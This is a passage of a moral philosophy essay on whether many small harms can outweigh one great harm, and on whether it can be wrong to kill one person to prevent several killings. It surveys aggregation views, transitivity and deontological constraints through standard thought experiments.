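The version about wrong acts brings the theorems closer to McMahan's claim about moral theories in general. It also changes the kind of verdict at issue, since the choice among A, B and C could be a moral dilemma. Some philosophers already accept that moral dilemmas exist, usually tragic ones in which a person has made conflicting promises or must abandon one of two children. This dilemma would be stranger, because the person choosing has done nothing wrong beforehand and one option is a world where everyone has an excellent life.

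## Can enough small harms outweigh one great harm?

Arrhenius's proof repeatedly uses trades in which one person loses and many others gain. Such trades are controversial even when the choice doesn't affect who will exist. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, imagines a health official with a fixed budget, who can either save one young adult from fatal appendicitis or prevent some number of people from becoming paraplegic. Is there any number large enough that the official should prevent the paraplegia? What if the official could instead spare people a mild headache for a day?

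In an online survey that Voorhoeve reports, 64 per cent of 532 respondents answered yes to the first question and no to the second. Another 31 per cent answered no to both, and only 4 per cent yes to both. Most respondents were philosophy students or philosophers, so the exact figures may not mean much. But there is some evidence that other people react similarly. In 1990 officials in Oregon ranked treatments for the state's Medicaid programme, which serves poor families, by cost-effectiveness. They ranked capping teeth above treating appendicitis, and this caused public outrage.

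In a well-known example from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him now, however many people are watching. If a billion people are watching, together they will miss about 28,500 years of football. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) joked during that year's tournament that some members of the Harvard philosophy department might act at once, but that the example fails as an appeal to common convictions.

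*Comparing Harms* (Norcross 1997) describes Fred, who is carrying the only cure for an outbreak of mild, hour-long headaches in the next town. On the way to the train he passes a baby drowning in a pond. If he stops, he will miss the train and everyone in the town will have a headache. It seems obvious that Fred should save the baby, however large the town is.

### Ten steps from a death to a headache

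The spectrum argument challenges this verdict by linking death to a headache through a series of harms, each somewhat milder than the last. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin made such arguments famous with examples about pain within one life, and Norcross gives a version in which the harms fall on different people. In the following version, each step multiplies the number of victims by a thousand.

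| Step | Harm | People who suffer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Death | 1 |
| 1 | Quadriplegia | 10³ |
| 2 | Paraplegia | 10⁶ |
| 3 | Loss of a leg | 10⁹ |
| 4 | Loss of a foot | 10¹² |
| 5 | Loss of a finger | 10¹⁵ |
| 6 | Broken leg | 10¹⁸ |
| 7 | Broken wrist | 10²¹ |
| 8 | Sprained ankle | 10²⁴ |
| 9 | Bad headache for a day | 10²⁷ |
| 10 | Mild headache for an hour | 10³⁰ |

Each row seems worse than the one above it. If so, 10³⁰ mild headaches are worse than a death. More exactly, these four claims cannot all be true:

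1. A thousand cases of any harm in the table are worse than one case of the harm just above it.
2. This comparison holds whatever happens to everyone else.
3. "Worse than" is transitive.
4. No number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

The second claim is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it. Someone can think a thousand cases of paraplegia are worse than one case of quadriplegia without having to think a million cases of paraplegia are worse than a thousand of quadriplegia. But if the first comparison holds whatever happens to other people, we can replace the thousand cases of quadriplegia one at a time, each with a thousand cases of paraplegia, and make things worse every time. Repeating this down the table leads from one death to 10³⁰ headaches.

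Norcross also gives a general argument that enough very small harms can outweigh any harm. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that this argument relies on a false assumption. It would not be enough to assume that for every harm, some lesser harm can outweigh it in large numbers, since the harms might keep getting milder without ever becoming as mild as a headache, as in Broome's objection to Parfit. A finite list of harms avoids this problem, but each step from one harm to the next then has to be plausible.

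### Accepting that the headaches are worse

People who accept full aggregation, the view that harms to different people always add up, reject the fourth claim. Their view implies that Fred should let the baby drown if the town is large enough.

One defence of the view that enough small harms can outweigh a great one is that nobody can imagine the numbers. There would be about 10¹⁹ times as many sufferers as people who have ever lived, and their headaches would fill more than 10²⁴ human lifetimes. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition about 10³⁰ headaches, but a weaker reason to distrust the one about the transmitter room, where the audience could actually exist.

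Norcross's main defence is that most people already accept something similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience. Few people think it wrong not to impose one. Norcross considers eight possible differences between this and causing a death to prevent headaches. For instance, we can't identify the victims of faster traffic, but bombing a city isn't more acceptable when nobody knows who is in it. Many drivers accept the risk, but children and people who die from the extra air pollution don't. The deaths are not quite certain, but giving the victim in the headache case a one-in-a-thousand chance of survival would hardly make that case more acceptable.

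Carlson thinks the analogy is dubious. A defender of the fourth claim could say that a speed limit spreads a small risk over people who nearly all benefit from faster travel, so it may be in each person's interest before anyone knows who will be killed. Norcross would point to the victims who never benefit, but they are as much a reason to doubt the speed limit as to accept that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

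Norcross (1998) gives a more direct argument in *Great harms from small benefits grow*. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to face a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because on average five of them would die. It also seems better for the five million each to face this risk than for them all to have a moderate headache for a day, since people take such risks to avoid headaches. By transitivity, one death is better than five million headaches.

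Someone who thinks that one death is worse than any number of headaches has reason to reject the second premise. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is under 1 per cent, so they should prefer the headaches. But they must then rule out a trade that each of the five million people would choose for themselves.

### Refusing to add

John Taurek rejected aggregation entirely in a 1977 article on whether the numbers should count. In his main example, one person needs all of a scarce drug to survive, while each of five others needs only a fifth of it. Taurek argued that nobody suffers the sum of five deaths. Each person loses one life, and the loss is as bad for the one as for any of the five. He would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance.

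This reasoning stops the spectrum argument at the first step, since a thousand cases of quadriplegia are no worse for anyone than one case. But it also implies that a rescuer who could reach either one drowning person or a million has no more reason to go to the million, which most people find harder to believe than anything full aggregation implies.

On a milder view, we should help whoever has the strongest individual claim, and numbers matter only between equal claims. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, explains one reason Frances Kamm gives for this: equal and opposing claims balance, so the unbalanced claims determine whom to help. If one person is on one side and two people with equally strong claims are on the other, the second of the two has an unbalanced claim. This view avoids the worst of Taurek's verdicts, but it still requires saving one person from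 losing a leg rather than a billion people from each losing a foot.

These problems matter most for contractualists such as Scanlon, who ask whether an act can be justified to each person separately. In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) argues that such a theory can make numbers count without directly counting them, and uses it to support a partly aggregative view. Scanlon has become less sure of his own approach, writing in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) that his two particular contributions to the subject, including the development of a specific moral theory, "may well have been mistakes".

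### A line between serious and minor harms

Another response is to reject a single step. Perhaps at some point in the table, no number of the lesser harms can outweigh one greater harm. If that point comes just after death, one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. If it comes between losing a finger and breaking a leg, one lost finger is worse than any number of broken legs.

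The most principled version draws the line at harms that stop people from doing the basic things that make up a good life, such as thinking, moving about or having friends. This seems better than picking a point on a scale of pain. But suppose a one-inch cut is just long enough to damage basic mobility, and a slightly shorter cut isn't. The view then implies we should treat one person with the longer cut before any number of people with the shorter one.

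The line might be vague, like the line between a heap of sand and a few grains. But each step in the heap puzzle removes only one grain, so it's easy to believe we missed the point where the heap disappeared, whereas each step here adds an enormous number of victims. A defender of the line has to say that at some step no number of victims would be enough, even if it is indeterminate which step that is.

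Ordinary risks make it harder to hold that no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Suppose driving to the chemist has a one in ten million chance of killing a pedestrian, and the medicine would cure someone's headache. If even this risk outweighs any number of headaches, the trip is wrong, and so are most car journeys. If the risk is small enough to ignore, ten million people may each make the trip, even though there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one pedestrian will die. Yet the view forbids curing the same ten million headaches by one act that is sure to kill someone.

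In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar tries to keep both judgements by assessing risks at the time people take them. This fits how we think about driving. It also means that whether ten million cures are worth the danger can depend on whether they come one at a time or all together.

### Counting only comparable harms

Most people in Voorhoeve's survey gave answers that fit partial aggregation, the view that harms add up only when they are close enough in size to the greatest harm at stake. Voorhoeve counts a harm as close enough if a person may avoid suffering it themselves rather than save a stranger from the greatest harm. A person may avoid paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, so claims to be spared paraplegia count against a claim to be saved from death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches don't count, however many there are. On this view, among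 the claims that count, we should satisfy those with the greatest total strength.

Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems treat minor ailments all the time. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments sometimes become dangerous. He adds that people may be willing to pay more for a system that covers minor ailments, in which case treating colds takes no resources from patients with appendicitis. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't cover every case.

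Adding a third option creates a more serious difficulty. Voorhoeve supposes that a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death and that a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, but that a lost finger is too minor to count against a death. If the official can only prevent either the paraplegia or the lost fingers, the official should save the fingers. If the official could also save one person from dying, the fingers no longer count, and the official should prevent the paraplegia. So if that person dies while rescuers are on their way to the thousand, the rescuers should turn around and save the fingers, even though they were never going to save the person who died.

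Voorhoeve compares this to the case of someone with a spare room, who may live alone rather than take in an asylum seeker. But if they once promised the room to a friend who now asks for it, living alone would break the promise, whereas taking in the asylum seeker would be a good enough reason not to host the friend. The friend's request therefore changes what they may do, even if they never host the friend. The comparison makes the reversal less strange, but taking in the asylum seeker was permissible all along, whereas the health official first has a duty to save the fingers and then, on learning of an option nobody will choose, a duty not to save them.

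Joe Horton has raised a further problem, which Hart illustrates with two hospital wards. Ward A has one dying patient, and Ward B has a thousand patients who will each lose a finger. The fingers don't count, so the doctors should help Ward A. Then a hundred people about to lose a limb arrive in Ward A, and five arrive in Ward B. On some versions of partial aggregation, the five limbs in B outweigh the death in A, the fingers then count again, and the doctors should switch to B. Hart agrees that this is disastrous, since Ward A gained far more of the new patients than Ward B did. He avoids it by first matching the claims that are closest in strength. The five limbs in B then cancel limbs in A, and the doctors should still help Ward A because of the dying patient.

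Hart thinks every partly aggregative view must accept a different oddity. On such a view, five lost limbs can outweigh one death, and a thousand lost fingers can outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. But if we combine the limbs with the fingers, and the death with the paraplegia, the second group outweighs the first, because the fingers are now competing with a death. Hart compares this to a football team that wins although each of its players is worse than their opposite number. I don't think this refutes the view, because claims can affect one another as players do, but the official has to know which patients belong to the same decision.

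### Choices made over time

In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) uses risk to argue that no partly aggregative view is adequate. In his example, a corridor has a billion buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives another person one of the billion tickets in a lottery whose winner will die. Pressing one button is like driving to get someone an aspirin, which is permissible and sometimes required. But pressing all of them cures a billion headaches and kills one person, and partly aggregative views forbid this.

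The problem arises even without risk. In Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio*, a rescuer makes three choices on three days, knowing all of them in advance. Suppose that 20 arms outweigh a life and 20 fingers outweigh an arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life.

| Day | What the view says to save | The alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
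| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

By following the view each day, the rescuer saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The alternatives would have saved twice as many of each.

Wu, who defends partial aggregation, describes two ways to respond. The rescuer could judge each day's choice on its own and accept the combined result. Or the rescuer could plan all three days together and save the two lives on Monday, even though this would be wrong if Monday's choice were the only one. Horton objects that the first approach might require the rescuer to make three choices whose combined result would be wrong to choose all at once. On the second, what the rescuer should do on Monday could depend on whether the rescuer will live until Wednesday.

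Wu points out that other common attitudes create similar conflicts. Someone who has no preference between coffee and tea, even when a dollar is added to either, may choose plain tea over coffee plus a dollar on Monday, and plain coffee over tea plus a dollar on Tuesday. They end up with one of each drink, when they could have had the same drinks and two dollars. But these preferences only permit the loss, whereas partial aggregation, applied one day at a time, requires the rescuer to save half as many people.

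### Giving up transitivity

Rachels and Temkin accept each step and the judgement about the two ends, and reject transitivity. In their example, a life containing two years of torture is better than one containing four years of slightly milder torture, which is better than one containing eight years of something milder still. After 24 steps, the pain is that of a mild hangnail and lasts about 33.5 million years. Transitivity implies that the two years of torture are better than the hangnail, yet most people would choose the hangnail.

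In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) explains how "better than" could fail to be transitive. If the goodness of an outcome depends only on its own features, rankings of outcomes should be transitive. But if the factors that matter depend on what the outcome is compared with, the rankings may not be. For example, duration might decide which of two similar pains is worse, while the difference in kind decides between torture and a hangnail.

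Norcross doubts the intuition about the ends. Two years out of 33.5 million is proportionally about two and a half minutes of an eighty-year life. He also imagines a long life of tasteless food, tedious work, unfulfilling relationships and a constant hangnail. It contains nothing like torture, but it could still not be worth living. A very long life with two years of torture could be worth living, so enough minor suffering and deprivation can be worse than torture. This doesn't prove that a hangnail alone could outweigh torture, but it undermines the idea that only similar suffering can.

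The standard objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose Ann prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. She starts with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with A again and has three dollars less.

Ann could foresee this and refuse the first trade, but in 2020 Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that works on people with foresight. In a pump of this kind, Ann can pay a dollar now to keep A for good. If she doesn't pay, she can take B, and if she refuses B, she gets a final choice between C and A. She knows she would choose C at the end, so she would take B at the second stage. Her choice now is therefore between B and A minus a dollar, and she pays, even though she could have kept A for nothing.

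Ann can avoid the money pump by planning to keep A and sticking to the plan, but she then has to choose A over C at the end, against her own preference. Another answer is that money pumps show only that cyclic preferences can lose money, not that goodness itself is transitive. This is right, but it doesn't help much if a moral theory is supposed to guide choices. If one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches form a cycle, a trolley driver who must choose between them has no permissible option, because another is always better. Letting the verdict depend on all the available options could avoid this, but it would lead to reversals like those in partial aggregation. Arrhenius's restated theorems also show that giving up transitivity doesn't remove the conflicts about what to choose.

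*The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2017) gives a better argument against cycles, one that involves no trades. If we add the same period of happiness to every item in the sequence, enough to make up for the hangnail but not for the torture, the last item is good overall and the first is not. Somewhere in the sequence, then, an item that isn't good comes just before one that is. But each item is supposed to be better than the next, so something that isn't good would be better than something that is. It is hard to see how that could be true, even if "better than" isn't always transitive.

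### How much the spectrum argument proves

A very simple proof shows that the four claims are inconsistent. It assumes that the list of harms is finite, that some finite number of lesser harms outweighs each greater one, that these comparisons hold whatever happens to other people, and that "worse than" is transitive. It doesn't assume that all outcomes can be compared. Someone who calls a death and 10³⁰ headaches incomparable still has to reject a premise, because the premises imply that the headaches are worse.

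The theorem is about which outcomes are worse, so someone could accept that the headaches are worse and still think it wrong to kill a person to prevent them. A prohibition on killing doesn't apply to Fred, who would be letting the baby die rather than killing it. But a theory could still condemn leaving the baby by appealing to a duty of rescue that doesn't depend on which outcome is better. Partial aggregation can take this form, so its defenders can accept full aggregation about outcomes.

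No theorem shows that every answer is intolerable. About 95 per cent of the survey's respondents denied that enough headaches could outweigh a life, but some philosophers accept that they could after thinking carefully about the alternatives. McMahan's suspicion therefore rests here on a strong pattern rather than a proof, because each known way of avoiding that verdict has its own drawback. The drawbacks of partial aggregation are mostly strange patterns of choice, but these can add up to something worse, as they do for the rescuer who saves half as many people.

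## Can it be wrong to kill one person to prevent five killings?

Commonsense morality limits what we may do to one person in order to help others. Suppose a surgeon learns that a colleague is about to kill two patients for their organs. The surgeon can prevent this only by killing a different patient and supplying the organs first. *The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns 2021) uses a case like this to explain constraints, which are rules against a type of act that hold even when breaking them would lead to fewer acts of that type. If there is a constraint against murder, the surgeon must not kill the patient, even though two people will then be murdered instead of one.

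Philosophers call moral theories with constraints deontological. Their main rival is consequentialism, according to which the right act is the one with the best outcome. Robert Nozick defended constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) but saw that they raise an awkward question. If the point of a rule is that people shouldn't be murdered, why keep it when breaking it once would prevent several murders? Scheffler asks in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, "How can the minimization of morally objectionable conduct be morally unacceptable?"

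Scheffler thinks the puzzle comes from an ordinary idea about rationality. If you want a goal achieved, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, then other things being equal it is rational to choose that option. Deontologists find murder objectionable, so presumably they want fewer murders, yet they sometimes require people to act in ways that lead to more.

The claims "murder is objectionable" and "never murder one person to prevent two murders" are consistent, although people call this the paradox of deontology. Scheffler asks for an explanation of why both should be true. If nobody can find one, that is a reason to doubt the constraint, but it doesn't prove the constraint false.

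### Doing without the constraint

The simplest response is to give up the constraint and say that people should minimise murders. The surgeon would then have a duty to kill the patient. In another of Bruns's examples, you would have to murder your rich uncle for his money if James would otherwise murder two uncles for theirs. Anyone could also give you a duty to murder a stranger by credibly threatening to murder two others unless you did.

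Consequentialists can say that people should nearly always follow a rule against murder, because people's calculations are unreliable. But if we stipulate that the killing will prevent the others and have no further bad effects, consequentialists have to approve of it. Many people find this intolerable, and consequentialists can't attribute that reaction to the difficulty of imagining large numbers, since the case involves only three potential victims.

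An absolute constraint is intolerable at the other extreme, because it forbids killing one person even to prevent a million murders. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally treated the ban on intentionally killing the innocent as absolute, while other deontologists allow exceptions to avoid a catastrophe (*Deontological ethics*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011). These exceptions need a cut-off. If it is 1,000 lives, one may kill to save 1,000 people but not 999, and it is hard to see why a single life should matter so much. But an arbitrary cut-off is much easier to accept than either extreme, so a moderate constraint looks like the best hope of avoiding a monstrous verdict here.

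### Keeping one's own hands clean

One natural explanation is that each of us is especially responsible for what we do ourselves. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, contrasts the rule "Each agent must not kill innocent people" with the rule "Each agent must minimize the killing of innocent people." The second is agent-neutral, meaning roughly that it gives everyone the same aim. The first is agent-relative, because it gives me the aim that *I* don't kill and you the aim that *you* don't. If morality gives the surgeon the aim of not killing innocent people, the surgeon fully achieves it by refusing to kill.

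Scheffler doubts that this removes the puzzle. An egoist who says that people should each pursue their own advantage has no reason to care how many others succeed. But deontologists think murder is objectionable from a point of view that takes everyone into account, not merely bad for the murderer, and this seems to be much of the reason why nobody should do it. The aim of avoiding one's own murders then seems to follow from the more general objection to murder, so it is strange for that aim to take priority over the objection. Bruns makes the related point about values that worrying about one's own record can seem self-indulgent when two people are about to die.

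An agent-relative aim also gives the wrong answer when all the killings are one's own. In an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson, a doctor has poisoned five patients and then repents. They will die unless the doctor kills a healthy patient and gives them the organs. The doctor will have murdered five people if they die, but only one if the doctor operates. Someone whose aim is to commit as few murders as possible should operate, but most people who accept constraints think this would be just as wrong as in the usual case.

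The obvious repair is to make the aim relative to time as well, so that each person should avoid killing *now*. This gives the right verdict about the doctor, who has already done the poisoning. But it makes the original explanation less convincing. If I am specially responsible for my own actions, I am presumably responsible for last week's too, and it isn't clear why today's should matter so much more.

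Hammerton argues that when deontologists try to specify exactly what a constraint requires, their theory turns out to be a form of consequentialism with agent-relative aims, fails to guide people in cases where commonsense morality does, or includes an implausible ban on aggregation. For example, a driver may be unable to avoid killing either one person or five. A rule that simply forbids killing condemns both options and so doesn't help the driver choose, while a rule requiring the driver to kill as few people as possible gives the driver an agent-relative aim of minimising killings.

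### What we owe to the victim

Perhaps the explanation lies in the victim's relation to the agent rather than the agent's own record. Steuwer (2022) defends an account of this kind in *Constraints, you, and your victims*. If the surgeon kills the patient, the patient has a complaint against the surgeon, whereas the colleague's two victims have a complaint against the colleague. They might also complain that the surgeon failed to rescue them, but that complaint is different and usually weaker.

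This makes the surgeon's refusal look less self-indulgent, since the surgeon is thinking about the patient. The repentant doctor, who stands in a terrible relation to all six people, is a harder case. A defender could say that the doctor owes it to the five to try to save them, but isn't entitled to use someone else's organs to do so.

A more radical reply is that the puzzle rests on a mistaken view of reasons. It assumes that a reason not to do something must come from the value of its not being done, which would give us the same kind of reason to stop others from doing it. Promises are a good counterexample. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore (2021) imagines that Abbey could break a promise to Abe to stop Bertha and Carla from each breaking a similar promise to someone else. Few people find it mysterious that Abbey should keep her word, because she owes it to Abe and never promised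 to maximise the number of promises kept.

The constraint against killing is harder to explain this way. Abbey's reason comes from her promise, which gave Abe a claim on her that he has on nobody else. But the reason not to kill people seems to depend largely on the importance of their lives, and the lives of the colleague's two victims are just as important. So the promise example shows that constraints in general aren't irrational, but it doesn't explain the constraint against killing, which is the most important one.

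*In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?* (1999) goes further and denies that constraints conflict with Scheffler's idea of rationality. People who accept a constraint against harming the innocent don't thereby acquire the goal of minimising such harm, or even of minimising the harm they do themselves, as the repentant doctor illustrates. Philippa Foot had earlier argued along similar lines that it makes no clear sense to call the outcome of an unjust act "better". Scheffler replied that we understand perfectly well what it means to ask whether violating someone's rights would produce better results. One can also state the puzzle just by counting violations, since it requires only the idea that no violations are preferable to some.

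Someone could prefer no murders to some without having the goal of minimising them, because they might have no preference between one murder and two. But it would be odd to regard murder as terrible and not care whether there will be one or two.

### Inviolability

Frances Kamm bases constraints on the status of persons. If it were permissible to murder one person to prevent two murders, everyone, including the two, would be someone others may use in this way. If it is impermissible, everyone is more inviolable. The two who are murdered don't lose this status, since their murderer acts wrongly. Inviolability concerns what others are permitted to do to someone, so the number of murders that happen doesn't affect it.

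This account has the advantages of applying to everyone in the same way and explaining why the surgeon can't make people more inviolable by killing one of them. But inviolability isn't the only status we could care about. If others may never kill to save me, I am less "saveable" than I would be if they were allowed to. A person facing murder might reasonably prefer to belong to a community whose members count as worth saving even when that requires killing someone else. Kamm needs a reason to think that inviolability is more important than saveability.

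There is also a danger of wishful thinking. Kamm and Thomas Nagel have suggested that it is in some sense better if we are inviolable, because the world then contains beings who matter more. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that we *are* inviolable, any more than the appeal of an afterlife shows that there is one. Bruns, who defends a version of Kamm's account, argues that our moral standing has priority over what happens to us. People who already accept constraints may find this illuminating, but someone mainly concerned about the two murders will probably ask why standing should come first.

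### Building the constraint into the ranking

Portmore thinks consequentialists can accommodate constraints by changing what counts as the best outcome. On his view, which prospects a person ought to prefer depends on which ends she ought to have, and an act is permissible if there is no alternative whose prospects she ought to prefer. If Abbey ought to care more about keeping her own promises than about how many promises others keep, she ought to prefer the prospect in which she keeps her promise to Abe. Consequentialists can accommodate a constraint against murder in the same way.

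This shows that someone can have constraints and still always aim at the outcome they ought to prefer. It doesn't by itself explain why the surgeon ought to prefer two murders by a colleague to one by the surgeon. Portmore tries to explain this with a Kantian theory of value, on which the worth of persons isn't simply something to produce more of. The view needs a further feature to deal with the repentant doctor, since a doctor whose only relevant end is to minimise their own murders would operate.

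Philosophers usually assume that a constraint must be agent-relative, but Tom Dougherty suggested that one could instead give everybody the single aim of ensuring that *nobody* kills to prevent more killings by others. This agent-neutral aim forbids the surgeon from killing the patient. However, the same puzzle seems to arise for the new aim. Suppose two other surgeons are each about to kill someone to prevent further killings, and I can stop them only by killing one person. If I kill, there will be one killing of the forbidden type instead of two. Either Dougherty's aim requires me to kill or it must contain another clause forbidding me to minimise such killings. Hammerton argues on more general grounds that deontology can't be agent-neutral.

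Dougherty's proposal does have the attraction of specifying what bystanders should hope for. The philosopher Kieran Setiya has argued that if I shouldn't harm one person to benefit others, then in general I shouldn't want anyone else to do it either. A recent argument against constraints starts from this plausible claim.

### What should a bystander hope for?

Richard Yetter Chappell set out the argument online in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) and has since published a revised version, "Preference and Prevention", in the first issue of the journal *Free & Equal*. In the background, five people are each about to murder someone. A sixth person, whom Chappell calls Protagonist, may be able to stop them by killing someone else. There are four possible outcomes:

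- Five Killings: Protagonist does nothing, and the five murders happen.
- One Killing to Prevent Five: Protagonist kills one person, and the other five survive.
- Failed Prevention: Protagonist kills one person to save the five, but they are murdered anyway.
- Six Killings: Protagonist kills one person for fun, and the five murders happen too.

If bystanders should want Protagonist to respect the constraint, they should prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. But once Protagonist has killed someone, it matters enormously whether the other five live. One Killing to Prevent Five should therefore be better than Failed Prevention, in which the five die anyway, by more than the badness of a single ordinary murder. Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings, since the same people die and Protagonist at least meant well.

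We can score each case in units of one ordinary murder, with Five Killings at 0. Six Killings is then at −1, because it contains one more murder, and Failed Prevention is no lower than that. If bystanders should prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five, then One Killing to Prevent Five must be below 0. The difference between saving the five and failing to save them is therefore less than 1, which means that preventing five murders matters less than preventing one.

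This is a valid proof that the preferences can't all be correct, assuming they are transitive. In the summary of the published paper, *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, Chappell points out that the proof works even if bystanders are merely *permitted* to prefer Five Killings over One Killing to Prevent Five. The proof doesn't show that Protagonist may kill, because a deontologist can keep the constraint and say that bystanders should hope Protagonist breaks it. Chappell calls this "quiet" deontology. The proof threatens the "robust" view, on which bystanders should hope that Protagonist complies.

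Setiya's defence of the robust preference doesn't help much. It suggests that people who can be saved only by killing an innocent person are already as badly off as if they were going to die, so "the damage has been done". Chappell replies that there would then be little to gain from saving them, which is exactly what seems unacceptable. One could instead deny that the preferences form a single ranking. Perhaps bystanders should prefer Five Killings when Protagonist is choosing between those two outcomes, but needn't rank it higher when comparing all four. As with partial aggregation, this avoids the contradiction by letting preferences depend on the available options.

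Most deontologists seem happy to accept the quiet view. In *Deontologists shouldn't vote*, Chappell reports that nearly everyone who commented on the paper accepted the view, with Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon as exceptions. One leading journal rejected the paper as uninteresting because the quiet view seemed so obvious. No published reply to the final version has settled the matter.

But the quiet view has strange implications. Philosophy News' excerpt from Chappell's *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* describes a deontologist who sees someone deciding whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will kill five, and shouts "Push! Push! Push!" Chappell also thinks quiet deontologists have little reason to persuade anyone of their view, since they should want others to act like consequentialists. A commenter on Chappell's summary replied that violating rights rarely produces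 better results in practice, so deontologists could still have good reason to argue against consequentialism in public. Chappell broadly agreed, but said this would make their public arguments strategic.

Outsiders might also hope that someone will break a familiar duty. For example, a defence lawyer may be obliged to keep a client's confession secret, even if everyone else would reasonably be glad if it leaked. And hoping that a murder happens is different from encouraging it, which could itself be wrong. The quiet view makes morality less unified than one might like, but it has no implication as bad as a duty to murder one's uncle.

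### Two dials and two prisoners

Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, raises a problem for moderate constraints that doesn't depend on bystanders. He targets the claim that some ways of harming a person are wrong even when they give someone else a somewhat greater benefit of the same kind. In his example, Mary works in a prison where two people, A and B, are being unjustly tortured with electric currents. She can't stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. The first adds one unit to A's pain and removes two from B's, and the second adds one unit to B's pain and removes two from A's.

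| | A's pain | B's pain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 3 | 3 |
| After the first dial | 4 | 1 |
| After the second dial | 2 | 2 |

Turning the first dial tortures A more in order to help B, which seems to be what the constraint forbids. Once Mary has turned it, turning the second dial tortures B more in order to help A, and B doesn't deserve torture either. Yet the two turns together make both prisoners better off. Huemer combines these judgements with the principle that if one act is wrong, and a second is wrong given that one does the first, then it is wrong to do both. It follows that Mary must not turn both dials, although turning a single dial with the same overall effect would clearly be permissible.

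The argument is valid, so a defender of the constraint has to reject a premise. One reply is that each prisoner would consent to the harmful turn on condition that Mary also makes the helpful one. But suppose A is so indignant at being tortured that he or she will consent only to the second dial, and B will consent only to the first. Then neither turn has the consent of the prisoner it harms, and the constraint still forbids an improvement that both prisoners prefer to Mary doing nothing.

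Huemer challenges the proposal that a harmful act is permissible when it is an essential part of a set of acts that benefits everyone affected. In one case, Mary has lost her memory. She finds A at 4 and B at 1, and doesn't know whether she or another guard turned the first dial. Under the proposal, she would have to find out who turned it before touching the second dial, although the prisoners are in the same position either way. In another case, Mary turns the first dial, quits her job, and meets the same two prisoners ten years later in another prison. If she then turns the second dial, it is hard to believe that the two acts excuse each other. Huemer asks why shortening the delay to one second should make a difference.

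The best answer is probably that Mary's plan matters and the length of the delay doesn't. If she sets out to turn both dials for the sake of both prisoners, we can judge the plan as a whole, and nobody has a complaint about it. In the ten-year case she had no such plan. On this view, whether she may turn a dial depends on what she intends to do next, and there is an awkward question about what she may do if she forgets the plan halfway through. These are real problems, but leaving both prisoners in greater pain would be worse.

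This case is almost the reverse of Wu's, in which a rescuer's three choices each seemed right but together saved half as many people. In both cases, a rule that is plausible for single acts gives a bad result when someone applies it to each part of a sequence. Consequentialism avoids this because it permits each turn as well as the pair. But Huemer, who thinks consequentialism deserves to be taken more seriously, admits that it has well-known unwelcome verdicts of its own, including the one about the surgeon. He also admits that we may be stuck with strongly counterintuitive results whatever theory we adopt, which is close to McMahan's suspicion.

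### How much risk of killing an innocent person?

Absolute constraints have another problem, because we are rarely certain whether an act would violate them. Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* discusses a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. If the skier is doing it on purpose, shooting may be justified defence of the ten. If not, shooting may kill an innocent person, which the absolutist says is always wrong. The absolutist therefore has to say how low the chance of innocence must be before shooting is permissible.

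In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three answers to how likely an act must be to harm an innocent person before an absolute constraint forbids it. If any chance is enough, nobody may ever shoot an attacker or punish a criminal, since a mistake is always possible. If only certainty is enough, the constraint almost never applies. The third answer is a threshold in between, above which no benefit can justify the act.

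Suppose the threshold is a 5 per cent chance that the person is innocent. Two skiers on different mountains each have a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, and each is about to kill ten people. Shooting either one is permissible, whatever happens to the other. But if the threshold applies to the combined chance of killing an innocent person, shooting both is forbidden, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 per cent. With a hundred skiers, the chance is about 98 per cent. On this reading, the threshold view therefore violates the principle that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not one does the other, it is permissible to do both.

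An absolutist can deny that it does. If the constraint protects individuals, each skier can object only to their own risk of being killed while innocent, which is 4 per cent however many other skiers there are. This removes the contradiction, but it also permits someone to shoot a thousand skiers in a thousand separate emergencies, knowing that about 40 of them will probably be innocent. Huemer raises a similar problem for Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent. Any working system of criminal justice will punish some innocent people, and those who run it know this. If the system is permissible because nobody knows *which* convicts are innocent, the absolute ban restricts much less than it appeared to.

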